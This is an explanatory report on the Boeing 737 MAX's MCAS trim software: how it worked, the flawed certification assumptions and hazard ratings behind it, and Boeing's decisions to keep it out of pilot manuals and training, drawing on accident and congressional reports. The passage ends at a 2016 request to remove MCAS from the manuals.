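# MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: automatic control that pilots were not told about

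## How MCAS moved the stabilizer and how a pilot could stop it

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. On both flights a false reading from one sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from either pilot. Regulators around the world grounded the type within days of the second crash.

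MCAS moved only one part of the aircraft, the horizontal stabilizer. A pilot's options for countering it depended on how the stabilizer works with the 737's other controls.

### Pitch control on a 737

Pitch is the nose-up or nose-down attitude of an aircraft. The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and the elevators are hinged panels along its rear edge. Pulling the control column back raises the elevators, which forces the tail down and the nose up. Hydraulic power moves the elevators, so the pilot does not feel the air's resistance directly. The elevator feel computer imitates that resistance by applying a force to the column that varies with airspeed and stabilizer position, according to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators.

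Pilots use the elevators for moment-to-moment flying and the stabilizer for balance. The whole stabilizer pivots through a range of 17.1 degrees, and its angle determines how hard the pilot must push or pull to hold the nose steady. Trimming the aircraft means moving the stabilizer until that force disappears. A scale in the cockpit shows the angle in one-degree units, with zero at the full nose-down end.

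A pilot can keep an out-of-trim aircraft level by pulling on the control column. US certification rules limit the pull a design may require to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands and 10 pounds for a long time. The elevators also have limited travel, so a stabilizer far enough out of position will overpower them. In its review of the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) concluded that repeated MCAS commands could move the stabilizer so far that the crew could not counter it with the elevators alone.

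A single electric motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, that raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. The pilots run this motor with switches on the control wheel, and the autopilot and other automatic functions run the same motor. The pilots can also move the stabilizer by hand, with two large trim wheels on either side of the console between the seats. Cables link these wheels to the stabilizer, so they spin whenever it moves. Moving the stabilizer one degree takes about 15 turns of the trim wheels. A pilot can stop the stabilizer by gripping a spinning wheel.

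Two cutout switches on the same console disconnect the motor. They are part of the runaway stabilizer procedure, the checklist for a stabilizer that moves when nobody has commanded it to. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the steps: pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the switches to CUTOUT, and trim by hand with the wheel, which is then the only way to trim.

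Turning the trim wheel by hand is slow and can take a lot of force. The wheel drives the jackscrew through cables, so the pilot works against the air load on the stabilizer, which grows roughly with the square of speed. Mistrim adds to this load because the stabilizer pivots near its rear while the jackscrew holds its front. When the stabilizer is too far nose-down, the pilot keeps the nose up by pulling the column, which raises the elevators. The air then presses down on the tail behind the pivot, which tends to lift the stabilizer's front edge and push the trim further nose-down. A pilot trying to wind the stabilizer back has to overcome that load as well. Easing the pull on the column would relieve it, but the nose would drop.

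In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), a panel of specialists who had taken no part in the original certification cited Boeing data showing that turning the manual trim wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational range of flight conditions. The panel found that FAA rules set no numerical limit for such forces and required only that controlling the aircraft not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. It later accepted a Boeing analysis that the wheel met this requirement throughout the certified range. The panel also found that the checklist for inoperative trim included a note that the forces might be high and that two pilots might have to turn the wheel together, but the runaway stabilizer checklist, which also requires the crew to use this wheel, had no such note.

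### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a competitor from scratch. It instead put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits so low that the engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Boeing mounted the larger engines further forward and higher to make room for them.

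The MAX's new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This made the control column lighter to pull when it should have grown heavier. Test pilots found the problem in the wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn at high speed that certification requires. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff reported that the resistance decreased as the pilots pulled harder.

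US rules do not allow this because a rising pull on the column is one of the cues that tell a pilot a stall is near. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack is too high. The FAA lists five sections of the certification code (14 CFR 25.143, 25.201, 25.203, 25.251 and 25.255) that together required a heavier pull on the column than the MAX would have had without help. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. If the software moves the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot is pulling, the pilot has to pull harder to get the same result, which restores the missing column force.

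The MAX needed MCAS to meet the rules on handling and column force. News accounts often called it an anti-stall system, which is a loose description. According to the FAA, tests for the aircraft's return to service confirmed that its basic stall characteristics met the rules with and without MCAS.

Boeing also had a commercial reason for adding MCAS. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the function was meant both to pass certification and to make the MAX handle so much like the NG that pilots moving from one to the other would need no simulator training. Certification alone would have forced Boeing to find some remedy, but the training aim meant that the remedy also had to leave the aircraft feeling like the old one. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, obtained by congressional staff, record a worry that presenting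 MCAS as a new function could lead to more training and certification work.

Boeing built MCAS into the Speed Trim System, which already moved the stabilizer automatically on older 737s to keep the speed steady during manual flight. That system operates most often during takeoff, climb and go-around, so a 737 pilot flying a climb by hand had good reason to think it was normal for the trim wheel to turn by itself.

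### The original logic, step by step

The accident reports and the FAA review agree on how the first version of the software worked:

1. MCAS could act only in the air, with the flaps fully retracted and the autopilot off.
2. One of the two flight control computers ran the function on any given flight, and the two took turns from flight to flight. The computer in charge used the angle-of-attack vane on its own side of the nose and ignored the other.
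3. When the reading passed a threshold, which varied with airspeed, the computer trimmed the nose down at 0.27 degrees a second. The size of the movement depended on speed and angle of attack. It could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, where the controls have less effect (an earlier version of the design had stopped at 0.6).
4. Once the reading fell far enough, the computer returned the stabilizer to roughly its starting position and the function reset.
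5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches. This also reset the function after a delay of five seconds. If the reading was still high at that point, MCAS began a new nose-down movement.

In the conditions Boeing designed MCAS for, the sequence ends at the fourth step. The pilot eases out of a tight turn, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS moves the stabilizer back. If the vane is broken or badly calibrated, the reading may stay high whatever the aircraft does, in which case MCAS does not move the stabilizer back.

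The fifth step made a false reading so dangerous because each command moved the stabilizer a certain number of degrees from its current position, no matter how far nose-down it already was. According to KNKT, Boeing designed it this way on the assumption that a pilot who used the trim switches would bring the aircraft all the way back to neutral trim. Each command would then start from the same position, but if the pilot trimmed back only part of the way, each would start further nose-down than the last.

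Suppose a pilot is flying by hand, climbing at low speed with the flaps just retracted. The aircraft is in trim with the stabilizer at 5 units, and the angle-of-attack vane that MCAS is using is stuck at a high reading. The starting point and the pilot's inputs are invented, but the rate, maximum and delay are those of the original software.

Three seconds after MCAS starts to trim, the stabilizer has moved 0.81 degrees. After a little over 9 seconds it has moved the full 2.5 degrees, to 2.5 units. The trim wheel has made about 37 turns, roughly four a second, and the pilot is pulling hard to keep the nose up. The pilot presses the trim switch, recovers 1.5 degrees, feels the column lighten and lets go at 4 units. Five seconds later MCAS starts again and moves the stabilizer down to 1.5 units. The pilot again recovers 1.5 degrees, to 3 units, and the third activation moves the stabilizer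 to 0.5 units, close to the nose-down end of the scale.

The pilot in this example trimmed in the right direction every time but still lost a degree per round. If the pilot had held the switch long enough to recover the full 2.5 degrees, each round would have started at 5 units and no loss would have accumulated, but the pilot would have had to keep trimming for as long as the reading stayed high. If the pilot had never touched the trim switch, MCAS would have stopped after its first movement, leaving the stabilizer at 2.5 units and the pilot holding a heavy but constant pull on the column. The example fits the flight data in one respect, the length of the first automatic movement, which NTSB reported as 10 and 9 seconds on the two accident flights.

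KNKT listed three ways to counter a false activation. The crew could stop using electric trim, so that MCAS would not reset. They could trim for long enough each time to return to neutral. Or they could use the cutout switches and trim by hand. These options are not equally available to a pilot who has never heard of MCAS. The first means leaving the column heavy on purpose, which goes against a pilot's training and makes sense only to someone who knows the reset rule. The second is closer to ordinary flying, but the nose-down movement keeps coming back. Only the third ends the problem, and it requires the crew to first identify the fault as a stabilizer problem.

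### Two changes from the older 737

The MAX also differed from the NG in two of the ways a pilot could stop unwanted trim, and official reports document both differences.

On the MAX, Boeing changed how the stabilizer trim responds when the pilot pulls back on the column. Every 737 model has column cutout switches, which are separate from the cutout switches on the console and work without any deliberate action. They interrupt the signal to the trim motor when the pilot moves the column in the direction opposite to the trim. On the NG, a pilot who felt the nose dropping and pulled back on the column would therefore also stop the nose-down trim, without having to diagnose the problem.

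MCAS could not work with this protection in place, because its purpose was to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back on the column. Boeing therefore modified the switching unit on the first officer's side to disable the protection against nose-down trim whenever MCAS was active and restore it afterwards. KNKT and EAIB both describe this change, and EAIB adds that pressing the trim switch would override an MCAS command at once but pulling the column would not interrupt it. The pilot's instinctive reaction of pulling back therefore no longer stopped MCAS, though it still stopped other nose-down trim, as it had on the NG.

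The console cutout switches changed as well. On the NG, one of the two switches could shut off only the automatic trim, so a crew with a faulty automatic system could in principle keep trimming electrically with the switches on the control wheel. On the MAX, Boeing relabelled the pair as primary and backup, and either one cuts all power to the trim motor. The FAA advisory board confirmed the difference, noting that the MAX's speed trim system, including MCAS, "cannot be disabled without also disabling all other electric" stabilizer trim.

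It is debatable whether this mattered, but the board thought it did not. It reasoned that separate switches would serve no purpose under the checklists then in force, and it discouraged crews from improvising outside published procedures, since a wrong action could make matters worse. It recommended no change. The argument is sound as far as it goes. An option that no checklist uses is a weak safeguard because a crew under pressure might well not think of it.

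But the board was judging an aircraft with redesigned software, in which MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer so far out of position. On the original aircraft, a crew that cut the power while the stabilizer was still well out of trim had to correct it with the hand wheel, which speed and mistrim might have made very hard to turn. Restoring the power would bring back their electric trim, but also MCAS. The order therefore mattered a great deal, because a crew that trimmed back to neutral before cutting the power would have an aircraft close to balance and a wheel they could turn.

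### The captain's authority and responsibility

Under US law (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft and has final authority over it. In an emergency that calls for immediate action, the pilot may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, whose standards are set by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, also gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for its operation, whether or not that pilot is at the controls. The US rule did not govern either accident flight, but Indonesia and Ethiopia are both ICAO members, and the US, Indonesian and Ethiopian systems share the principle. According to KNKT, the training manual that Lion Air's crews used also gives the pilot in command "the authority and responsibility for operation and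 safety of the flight."

Authority has two meanings, and the difference between them is central to the MAX case. In law, it is the right to decide, while engineers use the word for the power to move a control and for the largest movement a system can command. MCAS had authority in the engineering sense. It could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in a single activation, about a seventh of the stabilizer's whole range, and the original software did not limit the total movement from several activations. Responsibility, the duty to keep the flight safe and answer for the outcome, stayed with the captain throughout, even while the software was moving the stabilizer.

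Autopilots have moved control surfaces for decades while captains remained responsible for the result. But a captain switches an autopilot on, can see that it is engaged and can switch it off. MCAS had no switch of its own and became available when the crew retracted the flaps and flew by hand. The captain had the legal right to overrule it, but first had to notice that something other than the crew was trimming the aircraft.

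## What the certification documents assumed pilots would do

To certify the MAX, Boeing had to show the FAA what would happen both when MCAS worked and when it failed. The effects of a failure depended heavily on how the pilots responded, so Boeing's engineers wrote down their assumptions about how a crew would notice a false activation, how soon they would act and what they would do. The engineers used these assumptions to judge how dangerous the failure was. Most of the assumptions came from passages in FAA rules and guidance that the agency had generally written for other purposes.

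### How one rating limited the analysis

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list a system's functions and the ways each could go wrong, such as failing to act or acting when it should not, before they consider which parts might break. They judge what each failure would do to the aircraft, crew and passengers, and rate it minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much work the manufacturer must do to prove it. A major failure must occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion.

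Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of conditions an airliner routinely meets. According to the NTSB, Boeing used "major" to mean a remote chance of a failure that could reduce control capability or system redundancy, or add to the crew's workload.

A hazardous rating would have required two further analyses. One is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each component can fail and what would follow. The other is a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to every combination of failures that could cause it. KNKT found that Boeing produced no fault tree for unintended MCAS activation because the major rating did not require one.

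That fault tree would have shown that one wrong angle-of-attack reading was enough to make MCAS trim nose-down by mistake. When a design fails only if two independent parts fail together, engineers multiply the two probabilities, so two one-in-100,000 failures have a one-in-10-billion chance of occurring together. That calculation didn't apply to MCAS because it relied on a single sensor.

It is less clear that the sensor would have failed the numerical test for a hazardous rating. Boeing told KNKT of 25 stick shaker activations on 737s, mostly from angle-of-attack faults, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, right at the limit. KNKT's own estimate, based only on the MAX, assumed 250 aircraft with two sensors each, flying 2,000 hours per aircraft, and counted one failure. This gives one failure per million sensor hours, ten times the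 limit, but an estimate based on one failure and a round figure for flying hours is weak evidence. KNKT's better argument is that designers generally have to compare two sensors to meet a hazardous rating, and the major rating removed that need.

These probability calculations in effect treated the crew as perfectly reliable. As KNKT noted, the FAA's method leaves out human error, even though containing a failure often depends on the crew.

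A rough calculation shows how often crews would have had to save the aircraft after a false MCAS activation to keep the risk of a crash below one in a billion flight hours. The favourable estimate is one false reading in 10 million flight hours, halved because MCAS used only one of the two vanes on any flight. At that rate, crews would have had to save the aircraft about 49 times in 50. On KNKT's less favourable estimate, they would have had to save it 999 times in 1,000. Boeing never had to defend such a figure and would have struggled to produce one, since a joint FAA and industry study had concluded in 2002, according to the NTSB, that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

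### Four assumptions and where they came from

Boeing told investigators that it used the same assumptions in hazard assessments of flight controls on all its models. KNKT and the NTSB list four:

1. The crew will readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can override it by moving the flight controls "in the normal sense", without a specific procedure.
2. Countering the failure will not take exceptional skill or strength.
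3. The pilot will act immediately to reduce or remove the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
4. The crew will follow the procedures they have memorised.

In a 2019 presentation, Boeing said that the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column would alert pilots when MCAS activated. They could then return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim. If the nose-down trim continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow that checklist. It regarded the cutout switches as available but not required.

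The first two assumptions follow the wording of 14 CFR 25.671 and 25.672. Section 25.671(c) requires that a pilot be able to readily counteract probable malfunctions of the control system. Section 25.672, which covers systems such as MCAS, requires a design that lets the pilot initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal sense. Boeing's list restated these design requirements as facts about the crew, which made it easy to assume what the rules required Boeing to show.

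Hardware also supported the phrase "in the normal sense" on older aircraft, where a switch stopped nose-down trim when the pilot pulled the column back. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an engineering blogger's commentary on the official reports, traces this protection through six decades of Boeing airliners and argues that it kept trim runaways small. On the MAX, a pilot facing a false MCAS activation had to pull the column and also use the trim switches, and Boeing allowed no more time for the two actions than for one. The commentary argues that removing the protection should by itself have raised the rating to hazardous. That is one engineer's judgment, but it exposes a weakness in Boeing's appeal to its other models, whose safe record with these assumptions depended partly on the switch that MCAS disabled.

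The assumption about re-trimming comes almost word for word from Advisory Circular 25-7C, the FAA's guide to flight testing. The passage concerns the two limits on control force, one for a short pull and the other for a sustained pull. The circular classes the force a pilot feels just after a failure as short-term because "it is assumed that the pilot will take immediate action" to remove it. A test team can use that assumption to decide which limit to apply, but it is weak evidence of what an airline crew will do when the aircraft starts pitching down and they don't know why.

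Boeing relied on this assumption to show that the column force would stay within the short-term limit. It also relied on it to dismiss the risk of repeated false activations. Boeing told KNKT that engineers and test pilots had discussed these during development and judged them no worse than a single one, because the pilot would trim the aircraft back each time. That was true only if the pilot trimmed all the way back, which the accident crews did not always do.

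The closest support for relying on memorised procedures is Advisory Circular 25.1309-1A, the FAA's guidance on system safety, which lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure. But the NTSB pointed out that this depends partly on the manufacturer showing that its systems, controls and warnings are designed to minimise crew errors. A memorised checklist also helps only if the crew know which failure they have, and the guidance gave Boeing no reason to think the signs of a false MCAS activation would be clear.

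### What the three seconds meant

KNKT reports that Boeing followed FAA guidance under which a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. This figure appears twice in the FAA material KNKT describes, but not as a prediction of how quickly a crew will work out what is wrong.

14 CFR 25.255, on out-of-trim flight, requires an aircraft trimmed for cruise to remain controllable after the trim system has run for three seconds at its normal rate. The three seconds define how much mistrim the aircraft must tolerate. The guidance for testing autopilots and similar systems under 14 CFR 25.1329 allows at least one second for the pilot to recognise a failure, and in climb, cruise or descent at least three more before recovery begins. These minimum delays make the test harder, because a test pilot who reacted at once would show little about how other pilots would cope.

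The minimum delay used in a test is a poor guide to how long crews might take to respond in service. An aircraft that recovers comfortably after four seconds passes the test, but a crew could take eight or ten seconds, which is consistent with the guidance but outside the tested range. The effect of this extra delay depended on how far the stabilizer could move in that time, which Boeing changed late in the programme.

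### The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, about a year before certification, it decided that MCAS should also improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed with the flaps up. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 at high speed.

Boeing reviewed the hazard rating and left it at major. According to KNKT, Boeing reasoned that the high-speed cases had always been the more severe, and that the high-speed limit and the shape of the aircraft had hardly changed, so the earlier high-speed results still held and still set the rating for the whole flight envelope. This is reasonable for a single activation, because a degree of stabilizer movement has less effect at low speed, and a larger movement there is not necessarily more dangerous than a smaller one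 at high speed.

The time available to the crew changed a great deal, however. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, which gives these figures:

| Point reached | Seconds from start | Stabilizer movement (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Crew acts after three seconds | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Crew takes one second to recognise and three to react | 4.0 | 1.08 |
| Low-speed limit from 2016 | 9.3 | 2.5 |

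Under the original limit, MCAS finished moving before the three seconds were up, so a slow pilot and a quick one would face the same 0.6 degrees of mistrim, less than the 0.81 degrees that three seconds of trim would produce. The design therefore tolerated a slow response, at least to a single activation. Under the new limit, the safety case came to depend on how quickly pilots responded. A pilot who used the trim switches at three seconds would stop the movement at about a third of its full extent, and one who needed more than nine seconds would get all of it.

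The effect of repeated activations changed even more. According to KNKT, the stabilizer had 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel available, which would be used up by seven uncorrected activations of 0.6 degrees each or two of 2.5 degrees.

Rating the low-speed and high-speed ranges separately, each from a trimmed start, would also miss the effect of accelerating from one to the other. If MCAS trims the nose down while the aircraft is slow and the aircraft then accelerates, as it will with the nose down and the engines at climb power, the crew face the low-speed amount of mistrim at high speed.

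### What Boeing tried in the simulator

Boeing tested its expectations in late 2012, when its pilots flew MCAS failures in a full-motion engineering simulator. KNKT describes two hazards from these sessions, a false activation to the original limit of 0.6 degrees and a false activation equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim. The pilots faced them in a wind-up turn and in level flight. Boeing rated both hazards as major.

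Boeing created the failure by commanding the stabilizer to move at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a cause because it wanted to assess the response to the movement, whatever had produced it.

This choice removed most of what would make the failure confusing. A vane that reads too high also sets off the stick shaker and makes the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree, which triggers further alerts. None of these effects appeared in the sessions or in the stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed. Satcom Guru points out that a stall warning also makes the 737's feel system stiffen the column, so pilots in a real failure would have had to pull harder than the trim movement alone would require. The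 test pilots faced a plain trim problem with few distractions, so they were almost certain to recognise the movement readily, as the first assumption said a crew would.

Boeing also did not have pilots fly repeated activations, having already reasoned that they were no worse than one. The fault it left out, an angle-of-attack vane stuck at a high reading, would cause repeated activations.

Official accounts conflict on whether anyone tested the 2.5-degree case in the simulator. KNKT's report says in one part that Boeing evaluated the low-speed maximum in the simulator and rated it minor. It adds that in 2016, as in 2012, Boeing let the function run to its full authority and beyond before the pilot recovered, and that the elevators alone were enough to recover. The NTSB also reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after the March 2016 change. But KNKT's analysis,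 about 35 pages later in the same report, states that Boeing simulated the maximum only to 0.6 degrees and never to 2.5. HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, a news report on a presentation that Boeing gave the FAA, describes no re-evaluation between the design change and certification.

The account that includes a 2016 session is more likely to be right, because it is more specific, even giving a separate rating for the low-speed case, and the NTSB supports it. But it rests on Boeing's requirements document and on what Boeing told investigators, and KNKT does not explain why its own analysis contradicts it. It is more certain that Boeing relied on engineering analysis, without a piloted test, for the three-second case at low speed, and that no official account describes a session that combined the larger movement with a false sensor reading or with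 repetition. So even if a pilot did fly the full 2.5 degrees and found it mild, the result would apply only to a single activation with everything else working normally.

In a 2012 simulator test, however, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing kept the major rating and did not share the result with the FAA. An MCAS "Coordination Sheet" dated 11 June 2018, less than five months before the Lion Air crash, still included the finding. The sheet is among the papers behind the slides that the committee entered into the record of its hearing with Boeing's chief executive.

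One pilot's slow response shows how steeply the danger rose with time, from major at three seconds to catastrophic at a little over ten, but not how often crews would be that slow. KNKT notes that Boeing had also considered a false activation that continued until the pilot responded, and had given it the same severity as the three-second case. The two cases can be equally severe only if the pilot responds about as fast as the three-second case assumes, and Boeing had a result from its own simulator in which a professional test pilot responded more slowly.

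Moving at the MCAS rate without interruption, the stabilizer travels 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds. In 2012 only a fault that bypassed the 0.6-degree limit could have moved it that far, but after 2016 a single normal activation at low speed could come close. This change was a good reason to re-examine the 10-second result, even though the stabilizer has less effect at low speed.

### What the FAA could see

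The FAA might have questioned these assumptions if it had understood how MCAS had changed. In 2019 it chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight control system. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led the panel. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (October 2019) found that Boeing's submissions never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The documents were so extensive and fragmented that the panel found it hard to tell whether Boeing had fully shown compliance.

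The rules for updating an old design encouraged this. An applicant had to examine what it had changed and whatever the change affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack system and MCAS did not affect it, so nothing in the process drew attention to the sensor, even though the sensor affected MCAS. JATR members recommended that the FAA also require applicants to examine areas "affecting a change", and gave the link between the sensor and MCAS as an example.

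According to KNKT, Boeing considered bad angle-of-attack data in a separate analysis of single and multiple failures, and judged the effect potentially catastrophic until the crew recognised the problem. But its worst cases were two failures together, such as losing one vane and then getting a false reading from the other. Because two such failures were extremely improbable, the air data system passed. The stabilizer analysis covered unwanted trim but not what might cause it. An engineer would have had to combine the two documents to see that one bad vane could produce unwanted trim and many cockpit alerts at once.

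According to KNKT, Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the 2016 change, which let MCAS operate over a wider range with 2.5 degrees of authority, and gave the agency an updated system description. But Boeing did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, which specialists would have used to weigh the consequences of the larger figure. The FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known that the limit had more than quadrupled.

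The FAA had delegated a high share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, a common arrangement that JATR did not object to in principle. But JATR found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The FAA office overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and JATR heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing staff doing the delegated work. HeraldNet reports that MCAS received less scrutiny because Boeing presented it to the FAA as neither new nor novel, by comparison with its 767 tanker. Nobody marked MCAS for extra attention from human factors specialists. As a result, JATR observed, nobody designed tests of how well pilots could cope with it.

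JATR had about five months and limited access to some information, and it did not try to establish motives. In his covering letter, Hart asks whether poor communication caused the failure to see what MCAS's larger authority could do. KNKT stated more bluntly that Boeing did not submit the required documentation and that the FAA did not sufficiently oversee the work it had delegated.

### How far the documents support Boeing's defence

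Boeing has maintained that its assumptions were standard across its aircraft and consistent with FAA rules and guidance. KNKT, the NTSB and JATR support Boeing on the origin of the assumptions, which they all trace to FAA material. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, testified to the Senate as NTSB chairman that the FAA had approved the assumptions. JATR also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a version of an older type. Satcom Guru, a blog that otherwise criticized the design severely, found nothing improper or hidden in the MCAS safety assessment itself, only faulty reasoning that was openly stated. The blogger was writing about the JATR and KNKT reports, and the committee's account of the 10-second result suggests that this judgment was too generous.

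The defence of how Boeing used the guidance is weaker. Section 25.1309 requires the safety analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive, the action they must take and their ability to detect the fault. Boeing's simulator sessions left out most of the warnings. Advisory Circular 25-7C assumes that pilots re-trim at once, but this does not imply that a manufacturer could ignore repeated failures.

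Boeing also took a probability from that circular that, in JATR's view, did not belong in a safety assessment. Boeing rated unintended activation as hazardous in the operational flight envelope, which covers the less common conditions outside routine flying. A hazardous failure may occur no more than once in 10 million hours. According to Satcom Guru's reconstruction, Boeing put the chance of being in those less common conditions at one in 1,000 and concluded that MCAS could malfunction once in 10,000 hours and still comply. That limit was ten times looser than the one for the less dangerous case, which was rated major.

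The multiplication makes some sense, because a failure that does harm only in rare conditions poses less risk. But it treats the fault and the flight condition as unrelated, and a false nose-down command can itself push an aircraft out of its normal envelope. JATR, as quoted by Satcom Guru, said this was "not a standard industry approach". The panel understood the one-in-1,000 figure as a way to choose flight-test cases. HeraldNet called the calculation questionable and reported that it kept MCAS below the level at which Boeing would have needed at least two sensors.

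JATR also concluded, in a finding reproduced by Satcom Guru, that Boeing had gone against its own process instructions for safe design. Boeing had made pilot action a primary protection against MCAS failures before considering how to eliminate those failures or limit them through design or warnings. The MAX already had equipment that could have supported a more protective design. It had a second angle-of-attack vane, and according to Satcom Guru, each flight control computer contained a second processor that could have checked the first.

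## What pilots were told, and why MCAS was left out of the manual

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to catch a false MCAS activation, but when the MAX entered service in May 2017, its manuals and training courses did not explain MCAS. Boeing's engineers, managers and pilots left it out through a series of mostly small decisions between 2012 and 2017, and they often wrote down their reasons.

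### The money at stake in simulator training

An FAA office called the Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much extra training pilots need when they move from one version of an aircraft to another. Its staff and managers are separate from those who judge whether the aircraft is airworthy. The group compares the two versions and sets a level of "differences training" from A to E. For Level A, pilots may only have to read highlighted pages of a manual. Level B usually means a computer course with a test, and Level D generally means a session in a full-flight simulator. The group publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report. The report also lists information that the manufacturer must put into manuals and training material, so a system missing from it could easily be missing from the manuals too.

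Boeing wanted the MAX to require no more than Level B training, mainly because of cost, as it accepted in a 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. A pilot could finish a Level B course in a few hours, anywhere, on a tablet. For Level D, the pilot had to travel to a simulator that cost millions of dollars, and the airline lost the pilot's flying time. An airline that already flew the 737 NG would therefore save a lot of money by choosing the MAX over a new type from Airbus. According to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per aircraft.

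Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Level B was a design objective and that meeting it was part of his job. In May 2013 he sent senior managers a list of 14 open issues. One was keeping differences training to 16 hours or less of Level B, and he listed an autopilot change required by the addition of MCAS among the threats to that goal. The committee's staff treat this as a worry about MCAS itself, although the threat he listed was the autopilot change. The email still shows that managers connected MCAS with training almost four years before certification.

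The same pressure reached Boeing's technical pilots, who gave the evaluation group the information it needed. Their leader was Mark Forkner, whom a jury later acquitted of fraud. He wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing it "tens of millions of dollars". (The 2021 agreement gives the two technical pilots numbers instead of names, but congressional staff attribute one of the same emails to Forkner.)

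### How MCAS became part of speed trim

In November 2012 Boeing's designers drew up a light on the flight control panel to warn pilots when MCAS failed to activate. Boeing dropped the idea, and John Hamilton, then chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, testified in 2019 that the existing "speed trim fail" light already covered the function. Staff were still arguing about the warning in May 2014. In an email summarising one of their meetings, an MCAS failure was rated minor if the crew got a warning and major if they did not. The email also included a question about what a crew would do with the information, and a remark that the speed trim system was "not all that reliable".

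The light would probably have stayed dark on both accident flights, because MCAS did activate, in response to a false reading. It would still have been useful indirectly, because Boeing would have had to explain a labelled light in the manual, and every MAX pilot would then have known that MCAS existed.

The 2013 meeting notes show how Boeing staff planned to describe the system. On 21 May they wrote in a company compliance database that every "new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because it meant changing manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and describing the function as "revised speed trim". By 7 June they had settled on a compromise. Boeing would keep using the name internally but describe the function to outsiders, including in a presentation to the European regulator, as an addition to Speed Trim. An authorized representative, a Boeing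 employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, approved the plan. According to the notes, the advantage was keeping the name without "additional work due to training impacts and maintenance manual expansions".

Boeing disputed the committee's account of this episode in a September 2020 letter, pointing out that the team had decided to keep the name and that Boeing employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times, describing it as new. The committee's staff accept much of this. They agree that Boeing did not hide the system's existence from regulators, that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, and that no senior official attended the meeting. The notes are therefore poor evidence of secrecy but much better evidence of motive, since the people who chose the description recorded that they wanted to avoid cost, training and certification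 work.

The description of MCAS also affected the MAX's certification. The certification file contained 88 issue papers, which examine particular features of a design, but none was specifically about MCAS.

### The request of 30 March 2016

At 8:00 on the morning of 30 March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, approved the redesign that let MCAS act at low speed. At 11:16 Forkner emailed an official in the evaluation group and asked to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside the normal operating envelope. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

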